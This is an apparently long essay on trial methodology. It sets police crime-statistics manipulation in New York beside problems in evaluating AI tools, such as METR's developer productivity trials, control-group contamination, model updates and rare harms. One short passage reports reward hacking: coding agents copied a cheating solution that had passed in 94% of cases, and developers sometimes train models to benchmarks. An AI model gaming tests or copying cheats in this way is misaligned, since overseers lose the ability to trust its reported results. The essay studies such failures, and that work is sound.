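Adding police can also lead to more crime reports, according to research cited in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014), so a trial of extra police could understate their benefit. The paper also cites David Bayley, who listed 19 influences on the gap between recorded and actual crime and argued that nobody should use recorded crime to judge police without evidence that these influences are negligible or stable. In a randomized trial, the influences can change over time as long as they change equally in both groups, but a program that alters reporting breaks that condition. Such a change in reporting is one possible reason why victims' interviews and police records disagreed in the arrest experiments.

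Crash counts for driverless cars can mislead in a similar way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the crash reports that US regulators collect. Some companies have much better access to crash information than others, so a car that logs every bump may appear to crash more often than one whose operator learns only of the crashes that somebody reports. The raw counts also aren't adjusted for how far each company's cars drive. California has separately collected the number of times that test drivers or systems ended automated driving, and a company could lower that number by testing on easier roads.

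### AI that grades AI-assisted work

Language models can grade essays, medical notes or code far more cheaply than people. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that they tend to mark generously. Generous marking alone does not bias the result of a randomized trial, because it raises both groups' marks equally. A preference for AI-written text is more serious. If AI help does not improve essays but the grader gives AI-assisted ones an extra half mark, the trial will show a half-mark gain however many students take part.

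There is some evidence that language models prefer AI-written text. In a 2025 study summarized by *AI Research Briefs*, GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones 87–88% of the time, and AI-written scientific abstracts 77% of the time. But the AI versions may have been better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where bias is hard to tell apart from good judgment.

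Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce the models' bias as judges and sometimes made it worse.

The bias varies in strength. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models judging stories favored their own model family only slightly. Researchers could grade with another company's model, but that would not remove a general preference for AI-written text.

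### Police numbers under pressure

In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law.

In the 1970s, the FBI's crime total left out thefts of property worth $50 or less. Investigators found that police in Washington, D.C., were undervaluing stolen property, which kept thefts out of the total and made a crackdown on crime look successful. The FBI then began counting all thefts. That removed the incentive to undervalue property from its own total, but in 2006 New York's police still counted thefts above and below $1,000 separately.

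In 1994, New York's police introduced CompStat, a management system built around crime figures. Managers met regularly to review the latest numbers and assign credit or blame, according to Rutgers' *The Crime Numbers Game*. The department has reported that serious crime has fallen by about 80% since 1990. Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and his colleagues surveyed retired officers in 2012 and analyzed 1,770 responses.

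| Year of retirement | Knew of reports changed to make crime numbers look better | Average pressure to downgrade serious crimes, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.2 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.6 |

One of the retirees described a robbery that was recorded as a theft and an assault, both lesser offenses. Another said that thefts were recorded as "lost property."

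These percentages count an officer who knew of a single altered report the same as one who saw hundreds, so they don't show how many reports were altered. The survey's design also produces part of the rise after 2001. Eterno's team told everyone who had retired in 1994 or later to describe only events from 1994 onward, so someone who left in 1996 had about two years to report on, while someone who left in 2010 had 16. That can't explain the gap between the latest retirees and those who left before CompStat, because the earlier group could report on their whole careers. But some of the earlier group were recalling events from decades before, and may have forgotten more.

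Eterno and colleagues also compare police figures with hospital data. Emergency room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. The figure of 224 seems very low for a city of 8 million, so some of the increase may be due to hospitals keeping more complete records.

### The audits and the department's reply

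In 2011 Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its crime figures. Police said at the time that downgrading happened rarely, if ever, according to NBC New York's *NYPD Forms Crime Tracking Panel*. In 2013 the committee estimated that police should have recorded 619 more felony assaults in 2009, in addition to the more than 16,000 they did record, and 782 more in 2010. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) describes how this affected the crime trends.

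| Offense | Reported change, 2009 to 2010 | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four corrections make the trend look worse. The committee also cited misconduct in one Brooklyn precinct, where supervisors had allegedly pressed officers to downgrade crimes.

Kelly praised the report and accepted its recommendations. When a journalist asked whether officers manipulated reports on purpose, he replied, "the answer is, from time to time yes," according to Martin (2013) in *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds*. But the committee called the audit program robust, and the officers it interviewed denied feeling pressure from their superiors. Morganteen (2013) reported Eterno's objection that the department had chosen those officers' four precincts.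 The New York Times reported that the department had also disputed the findings and methods of one of Eterno and Silverman's surveys.

Smith and Purtell make the best case for the official figures. They compared New York's checks with those of eight other large departments and judged New York's to be the most thorough in use. They also cite research showing that the city's police figures moved closely with victim surveys and that its homicide count agreed well with the medical examiner's. But they did not watch any audits, and they thank the New York City Police Foundation for funding evaluations of the department.

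Officers sometimes misclassify crimes because they honestly disagree with the department's rules. Under those rules, a scratch from a thrown telephone counts as a felony assault, and an officer might think that excessive.

Manipulation on the scale the committee found could not have produced an 80% fall in recorded crime. Even if police had recorded every serious crime in 1990 and only three-quarters of them at the end of the period, the true fall would still have been about 73%. But the committee based its estimates on error rates in existing reports, so they don't count complaints that officers never wrote down.

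Even small recording errors can hide a program's effect in a trial if they differ between the groups. If a program cuts crime by 5%, and commanders in the control areas leave out 5% of offenses while those in the program areas record everything, the benefit disappears from the data. If both groups leave out the same share, the estimated percentage effect stays correct.

### Usage targets and benchmark scores

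Similarly, employees whose managers rank them by how often they use AI can raise their rank by asking a chatbot for things they don't need. Asking them how much time AI saves isn't a reliable check, since software developers have misjudged how fast they worked with it.

In Penda's first study, staff could have gamed one measure, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert. An officer could clear an alert by editing the patient's record without changing the treatment. Physician raters did find fewer errors in the tool group, but they were reading the same records. Nothing suggests that the officers cheated, but a separate check on treatment, such as pharmacy records, would have made the result more convincing.

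AI systems can game a measure without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, much as schools coach students for a college entrance exam. Agents can also pick up shortcuts while working. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94% of coding agents copied a cheating solution after seeing one that had passed.

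Training to a measure can also bring real improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed methods for reducing problems such as deception in other models, working directly to improve benchmark scores. The best methods also did well on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer test conversations. Testing on a held-back measure shows whether a gain extends beyond the score used to produce it, but not what happens to people who use the model.

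### Choosing the outcome after seeing the data

Police commanders can switch outcome measures when the first one disappoints. Moskos (2010) writes in *Juking the Stats* that New York commanders whose crime numbers were not down needed other numbers to show that they were doing something. They could use the internal counts of police activity that the department called "productivity."

Researchers can do the same thing less visibly. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example tests a useless assistant on 1,000 applicants, with another 1,000 as a control group, and records ten unrelated outcomes. As when researchers test many subgroups, a false success is quite likely, with about a 22% chance of at least one statistically significant benefit. On average, the best of the ten results would be about 1.54 standard errors above zero. If each outcome has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points,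 the useless assistant would seem to improve its best outcome by 3.4 points, more than the 2.5 points that offering a working assistant achieved in the original example. AI products make this easier because they log many possible outcomes, such as messages sent, minutes spent and suggestions accepted.

Changing the outcome isn't always dishonest. Tutor CoPilot switched from the year-end math test to lesson quizzes, but it disclosed the change and also reported the disappointing test results, so readers could decide how much weight to give the quizzes.

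### Protecting the measure

The most direct protection is to have someone with no stake in the result record the outcome. New York's audits offered partial protection. The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say* reports that auditors arrived unannounced at each precinct twice a year, checked 300 complaints and phoned some of the victims. These checks could catch an officer who had rewritten a robbery as a theft, but not one who had sent a victim away without taking a report. The auditors also worked for the department. The outside committee was more independent but had no power to demand documents.

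AI evaluators face the same trade-off. Lin and colleagues note that the company operating a system often has the most complete logs, so evaluators who need those logs may have to depend on a company with a stake in the results. One remedy is to agree before the trial on exactly which logs the company will hand over, including records of failures.

Blinding assessors to which group a person belongs to keeps them from favoring one group on purpose, but it works poorly when they can easily recognize AI-assisted writing or when the AI wrote part of what they are reading. Testing people later without the tool, as the Turkish and Taipei school trials did, avoids this problem when the goal is learning, but it doesn't work for a medical assistant that clinicians will always have available.

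Two sources of data are better than one if they are likely to fail for different reasons. Police and medical examiners both count homicides, so a police commander can't hide a homicide as easily as he can relabel a robbery. But Mukundan and colleagues warn that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. A company that compares AI usage logs with managers' ratings gains little if the managers base their ratings on the logs.

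Pre-registration means publishing the primary outcome and the analysis plan before the results are known. This makes it easy to spot a later change of outcome, but it doesn't make a bad proxy any better. The plan should also name a fallback outcome in case the primary one becomes unusable. For example, a tutoring trial could name one for students who change tutors.

Long follow-up lets researchers measure the goal itself, but it is slow, and the comparison may become unfair if more people drop out of one group than the other. The Swedish mammography trial would need many more years to show whether AI-supported reading prevents deaths. Health systems will make decisions about such software before then, but linking the two groups to death records now would let researchers check those decisions later.

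## What if the AI and its users change during the trial?

The AI and the people who use it can change during a long follow-up. The evaluator METR ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its early-2025 trial of software developers working with and without AI. In the second trial, which began that August, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR judged the new data unreliable.

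### Slower with AI, but convinced otherwise

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces, as they could in trials that count pull requests.

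Across 246 tasks, the average time was 34% longer with AI. But chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, so the researchers adjusted for the forecasts:

*log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)*

Here *AI* is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and *e* to the power *b* is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. After this adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

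The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Becker's team found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers already knew their code very well, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere a model could read it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and when they used AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

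With only 16 developers, the result might not have been replicated even if AI had not changed. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The same analysis estimates the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%.

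### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

For the repeat, METR recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial. By then many developers were using agents, which can carry out a whole programming task on their own.

| | From February 2025 | From August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57 |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Time with AI, original developers | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
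| Time with AI, new developers | – | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. Still, the change among the original developers is larger than chance would easily produce. A rough calculation that treats the two trials as independent suggests that the ratio of time needed with AI to time needed without it fell by 31%, with a plausible range of 5% to 50%. Better tools or more practice with them could explain the drop, but the developers who came back may also have differed from those who didn't.

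METR (2026) thinks the later figures probably understate how much AI helped. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably added to the refusals. After the original trial in 2025, one participant had already said they were unlikely to join another because they would have to do some work without AI. Of those who joined the repeat, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

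An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI cuts the time by 5% on 60% of tasks and by 50% on the other 40%. The average saving is:

*0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%*

| Share of high-saving tasks that developers hold back | Average saving the trial finds |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 5% |

Random assignment works perfectly in every row. The 5% is a correct estimate for the tasks that entered the trial, but not for all the developers' tasks. Recruiting more developers who hold back the same tasks would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

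Developers can also drop tasks after they are randomly assigned, which biases the comparison between the two groups. Suppose half the tasks take one hour with or without AI, and the other half take four hours without AI and two with it. The averages are 2.5 hours without AI and 1.5 with it, a saving of 40%. If developers abandon every long task they have to do without AI, the average without AI falls to one hour, and AI seems to make work take 50% longer. Adjusting for forecasts helps only if some long tasks remain in the no-AI group. METR reports that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and one developer finished none of them.

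Agents also made working time harder to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the developer records the same hour for both tasks, one hour of work appears as two in the data.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. The time saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest savings, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favored a large saving, so 20% is not a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because nobody has data on the tasks that developers held back.

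### More work, or more valuable work?

Even a complete set of tasks wouldn't solve the problem that people choose different work once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, until AI halves the time for a pull request.

The old day's work of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But if the engineer still divides the day evenly between the two tasks, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours before, a gain of 50%. The gain in the value of the work should lie between the two figures, because some of the extra pull requests were not worth writing until they took less time.

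The range widens as AI improves. If AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old mix of tasks and 200% on the new mix. In METR's example, the gain in value is 124%. These limits hold only if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose accordingly, but the developers in the original trial were wrong even about whether AI helped.

### Models that change without notice

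The developers in METR's trial chose their own tools, so they knew roughly what they were using. In other trials, the AI may change without anyone telling the researchers. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a public model began refusing more requests while their team was preparing an experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

Suppose a six-month trial uses a model that raises test scores by two points, and after four months the developer replaces it with one that raises them by eight. If equal numbers of people join each month, the average gain is four points, which is not the effect of either model. If enrollment doubles for the last two months, the average becomes five, even though each model's effect is the same as before.

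That average can still be useful, for example as a measure of what a subscription was worth over those six months. Paskov's team consider the comparison sound as long as everyone in the AI group gets each update at the same time. If some participants get the new version earlier than others, the comparison is harder to interpret because people in the same group are receiving different interventions.

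Researchers who know the date of an update can estimate the effect separately before and after it. But the difference between the two estimates is an interaction, so a trial just large enough to detect the average effect will usually be far too small to show whether the update changed that effect.

Paskov and colleagues rated how well experience from older trials prepares researchers for each problem that the practitioners raised.

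| Problem | Precedent in older trials |
|---|---|
| The model changes during the trial | Weak or absent |
| Choice of control condition, contamination, uneven and growing skill with AI, no blinding | Exists, but the usual remedies are inadequate |
| Unrealistic tasks, hard-to-recruit participants, poor documentation, applying results to later models | Exists, and the usual remedies mostly work |

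Interventions in criminology can also change during a trial. During the predictive policing trial in Shreveport, for example, patrol hours fell by nearly two-thirds. RAND's evaluators could count those hours, but researchers who use a model through a company's website may have no way to tell that it has changed.

### When the control group has AI too

The control group in an AI trial can easily be contaminated because anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. METR's original trial had some contamination even though developers recorded their screens. In three of 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI, or about 6%, the developer used it anyway, at least once by accident.

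Contamination shrinks the measured effect in proportion to the gap in use:

*effect of the offer = effect of using AI × (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the control group)*

Suppose using an AI raises a person's score by 10 points, and 80% of the AI group use it. If nobody in the control group uses it, the AI group should score 8 points higher on average. If half the control group use it, the expected difference falls to 3 points, and detecting it takes about seven times as many people.

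Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which AI use differed little between the treatment and control groups. The company gave 400 social scientists two months of its coding agent, Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. In the Claude Code group, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The Claude Code group started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. These results measure the effect of offering Claude Code to people who could already use other AI, which is probably much smaller than the effect of having AI compared with having none.

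Practitioners suggested to Paskov's team that researchers could limit contamination by blocking websites, handing out restricted laptops or keeping the two groups apart. They also proposed an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty so that researchers could exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but excluding the data is risky because people who break the rules to get AI may be the keenest or the most pressed for time, and removing them from only one group makes the groups less comparable. Researchers would do better to keep everyone in the analysis and use the admissions to estimate how much AI use differed between the groups.

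Whether AI use in the control group counts as contamination depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A hospital whose doctors already consult free chatbots needs to know whether a paid system does better than those chatbots. A trial whose control group used no AI would not show this. Even METR's no-AI condition allowed search engines, some of which use AI.

If the control group's AI is also updated over time, each trial can miss how much has changed since the first one. Suppose each of five new models lets people finish 10% more work than the model before it. Five trials, each comparing the newest model with its predecessor, would each find a 10% gain, though people with the fifth model finish 61% more than people did at the start. One of the practitioners compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. Researchers can multiply the five results together to estimate the total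 gain, but the errors accumulate too.

### Practice and expectations

Users also get better at working with AI. A practitioner at an AI company said that a complete novice may gain little from a tool that they could use well six months later. A short trial with beginners could therefore miss most of the eventual benefit.

METR's original trial provides little evidence on this because so few of its developers had much experience with Cursor. Developers showed no clear improvement with practice over their first 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then told the researchers that they had misreported their own experience and had over 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks moved the estimated speedup above 50 hours to roughly zero.

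People may also get worse at working without AI. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour with or without AI. A year later it still takes an hour with AI, but the developer is out of practice and needs 70 minutes without it. A trial would then find that AI saves 14% of the time, even though the developer is no faster than before. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility, which is another possible explanation for the improvement between METR's two trials.

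People's beliefs about AI can influence results too. Drug trials address this by giving the control group a placebo, so that nobody knows who has the real drug. Similarly, in the Los Angeles police's predictive policing trial, officers got the same kind of map whether a model or an analyst had drawn it. But people working with a chatbot know they are using one. Some developers in METR's study said that taking part had led them to use AI more than was productive, so the experiment itself may have caused part of the slowdown.

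Researchers can at least keep the people who judge the results from knowing which participants had AI. Paskov's team add that a company that wants to know how deployment will go should leave the effects of participants' expectations in the results, because employees who are given AI at work will have expectations about it too. Those effects are more of a problem for someone who wants to measure the model's own contribution.

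### Ways to keep up

Freezing the model during the trial makes it clear what was tested, provided the developer agrees to keep the old version running. But by the time the results appear, users outside the trial will be using a newer version. A frozen version suits research on how people respond to AI advice of a given quality. A buyer who will receive every update may learn more from a trial that lets the model change and records which version each person used.

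Randomizing developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to hold particular tasks back, since each person would know in advance whether they had AI. But METR expects that even more developers would refuse to take part if they might have to give up AI entirely. The trial would also lose power, because differences between fast and slow developers cancel out when the same person works both with and without AI, but add noise when each person does only one or the other. If those differences account for a fifth of the variation in task times, and each developer does 14 tasks, about the average in METR's repeat, the trial would need roughly 4.5 times as many developers, or more than 250 instead of 57.

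A short, well-paid trial makes it easier to recruit people willing to go without AI for a few days, and the model has less time to change. But users also have no time to learn, or for their unaided skills to fade. Those slow changes may account for most of the effect of a tool that people will use for years.

METR had listed no third trial of its original design by late August 2026, but it has since tried giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published on November 30, gave participants eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design avoids the two worst problems of the earlier repeat because nobody had to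 work without AI and nobody could hold back a task. However, it can't show how either model compares with no AI, and one programming task is a narrow basis for conclusions about research in general.

Repeating a small trial with each new model would produce results while they still matter. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes cheap experiments along these lines, including comparisons of people working alone with people using the latest AI. But small trials give noisy results. Detecting a change between two trials takes twice as many people in each trial as detecting an effect of the same size in one trial, so a single pair of small trials will rarely show whether a new model is better. A long series with similar tasks and participants could reveal a trend, as long as the researchers publish every round and not just those with striking results.

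### Results about retired models

In most trials, the tested model is out of date by the time the results come out. How much we can still learn from a result depends on what caused it.

Among the causes of a trial's result, the model's mistakes are the most likely to disappear. Developers in METR's trial lost time cleaning up poor suggestions from early-2025 models, but current models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. We therefore can't infer from the trial's 19% slowdown how coding agents affect developers now.

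Effects that come from how people respond to AI may last longer. Students who let a chatbot do their math practice, as in the Turkish trial, will not practice more just because its answers improve. Better advice would not help Penda's patients much if clinical officers kept ignoring it, though they might come to trust a model that was rarely wrong.

The gap between developers' actual and perceived speed may be another lasting result. In METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), the median respondent among 349 technical workers said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. Seven people estimated at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions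 about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

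## Can a field trial show that a deployment is safe?

Most of the trials described so far were designed to detect a benefit. Showing that a deployment is safe is harder, because a trial can miss harms that are too rare to appear among its participants, that appear only after the researchers stop collecting data, or that affect people outside the trial.

### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose nobody in a trial of *n* people suffers a particular harm. The true rate could still be above zero. If each person has the same small chance *p* of being harmed, the chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

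*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 / n*

If none of the n patients in a group suffers a particular harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The second Penda trial in Kenya, where physicians reviewed every reported safety event, had 4,693 patients in its AI group. For any harm that none of them suffered, the true rate could be as high as 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560.

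| True rate of harm | Chance that 4,693 patients include no case | Cases per million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,560 | 5% | 640 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 10 |

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 patients without a single case.

Even these figures are optimistic. They hold only if somebody notices every case and patients are independent. If half the cases go unnoticed, the limit doubles from 1 in 1,560 to 1 in 780. Penda's patients were also not fully independent, because they shared 52 clinical officers. The design effect of 1.5 that the researchers planned for would alone raise the limit to about 1 in 1,040.

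The rule works only for harms that almost never happen without AI. Patients also die or get the wrong drug without AI, so for these harms researchers have to compare the rates in the two groups, which takes far more patients. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients normally suffers a serious complication and an AI system raises that to 1.5 in 1,000. By the sample-size formula used for the Penda trial, detecting the increase would take about 78,000 patients per group. If the complication never happened without AI, about 6,000 patients with no cases would be enough to rule out the same extra risk.

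### Boys who did worse thirty years later

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a support program for boys that began in 1939, shows that a harm can appear late. According to *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, psychologists matched 650 boys into pairs on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942. Counselors visited each remaining boy assigned to them about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime.

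The criminologist Joan McCord traced 98% of the men between 1975 and 1979. In *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, McCord (1981) counted how many had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. These men made up 42% of the treatment group and 32% of the control group, a gap of ten points with a rough 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points.

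McCord suspected that the counselors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to fulfill them. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) discusses another of McCord's explanations, that boys at the summer camps encouraged one another by boasting about what they had done. The coin toss can't show which explanation is right, because it assigned boys to the whole program, not to separate parts of it.

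The finding has some weaknesses. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that McCord kept men in the analysis when their matched partner could not be found, though this probably matters little because only 12 of the 506 men were missing. A bigger concern is that McCord examined many outcomes and the groups did not differ on several of them, including the number of serious crimes, so some of the apparent harm may be due to chance.

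By the end of 2017, 91% of the treatment group and 85% of the control group had died. Comparing matched pairs, the researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the earlier effect on mortality had not persisted. But nearly everyone born around 1929 had died by then, so comparing the shares still alive is a weak test, and the timing of deaths is more informative. At any given age, the death rate was 18% higher in the treatment group, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. The program may have had no effect on how long the men lived, but these data don't rule out a lasting harm.

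### Deaths after an arrest

The Milwaukee arrest trial of 1987–88 measured repeat violence over months and found no lasting benefit from arrest. Sherman and Harris later searched death records for all 1,125 victims. After 23 years, 70 of the 754 victims whose partners police were assigned to arrest had died (9.3%), compared with 21 of the 371 whose partners were assigned a warning (5.7%). The risk ratio is 1.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 2.63. A higher share of victims died after a full arrest, which meant longer detention, than after a short one (10.6% compared with 8.0%), though chance could explain this difference.

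| Victims | Died, partner arrested | Died, partner warned |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| White | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Employed | 8.0% | 1.9% |
| Unemployed | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Partner had no earlier arrest | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Partner had an earlier arrest | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The effect was statistically significant for only three groups in the table: Black victims, employed victims and victims whose partner had no earlier arrest. This doesn't establish that the effect differed between groups.

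Sherman and Harris first asked whether arrest affected murders, but only three of the 91 deaths were murders. Heart disease and other internal illnesses account for nearly all the gap. The researchers suggest that seeing a partner arrested caused lasting stress, which can damage the heart, but nobody measured the victims' stress.

The result is fragile. One more death in the warned group would have widened the interval to include no effect, and the researchers think their search probably missed a small number of deaths. The groups also differed more at the start than random assignment should allow, with three of eight recorded characteristics clearly unbalanced. In the arrest group, more suspects had jobs, more suspects had earlier arrests (67% against 58%), and more victims had earlier arrests (29% against 21%). Booking a suspect may have helped police find his earlier record, but that can't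 easily explain the difference among victims, whom police did not arrest in these cases. Adjusting for all three characteristics raised the estimated effect to an 85% higher death rate, so these imbalances don't seem to explain the result, though other differences between the groups might.

Sherman and Harris call their analysis an exploration and want researchers to repeat it with victims from the Charlotte, Miami and Omaha trials. They also argue that the finding may already justify putting the burden of proof on supporters of mandatory arrest. One unexpected result is not enough to justify that, but it is a good reason to do the replications soon.

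Follow-ups like these are possible only if researchers keep the list of who was in which group. An arrest happens once, so the warned group remained a fair comparison for 23 years, but people who go without an AI system during a trial will often start using one soon after it ends. A later follow-up would then compare people who started early with people who started late, and could miss a harm that both groups eventually suffer.

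### Harms that move next door

When police concentrate on one street, offenders may go to another. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can make a trial's result wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose a trial compares 100 patrolled streets with 100 control streets, and each group would have 1,000 crimes a year without extra patrols. The extra patrols reduce crime on the patrolled streets by 100.

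| What happens elsewhere | Patrolled streets | Control streets | Effect the trial finds | True change in total crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 1,000 | 10% fall | 100 fewer |
| 60 crimes move to control streets | 900 | 1,060 | 15% fall | 40 fewer |
| 60 crimes move outside the trial | 900 | 1,000 | 10% fall | 40 fewer |
| Patrols also deter 40 crimes on control streets | 900 | 960 | 6% fall | 140 fewer |

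The trial's measured effect is largest in one of the two cases where the patrols do the least good, because crimes displaced to the control streets raise the count there.

In 2016 the city of Bogotá used a lottery to assign 1,919 high-crime streets to doubled police patrols for eight months, better municipal services, both or neither. Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2021) report in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* that crime on the treated streets fell modestly at most, and property crime seemed to move nearby. They could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%, although there were signs that murders and rapes had declined.

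The Bogotá result seems unusual. Meta-analyses of hot-spot policing, including those by Anthony Braga and colleagues, more often find that crime also falls on nearby streets, possibly because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols stop. Evaluators therefore need to measure displacement rather than assume it occurs.

AI systems could displace harm in the same way. A bank that uses AI to block fraud may send the fraudsters to a bank without it. An AI adviser for job seekers may help them take jobs that other applicants would have got. If those applicants are the control group, each such job will count twice, once as a gain for the AI group and once as a loss for the control group. Researchers can check for this by randomly varying the share of job seekers offered the adviser from town to town. If people without the adviser do worse in towns where many others have it, some of its benefit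 comes at their expense.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Few AI trials have measured harm to users as a main outcome. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

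By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. But every group used the chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

Heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their loneliness and dependence at the start. But the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked to the chatbot, so heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot more.

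The trial randomly assigned people to type or speak to the chatbot. The researchers report that people who spoke were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely on a scale from 1 to 4, a tiny difference. The researchers also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which weakens the comparison because the random assignment affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day when typing and 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice. Comparing people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typists who were keener than most with roughly average users of the expressive voice.

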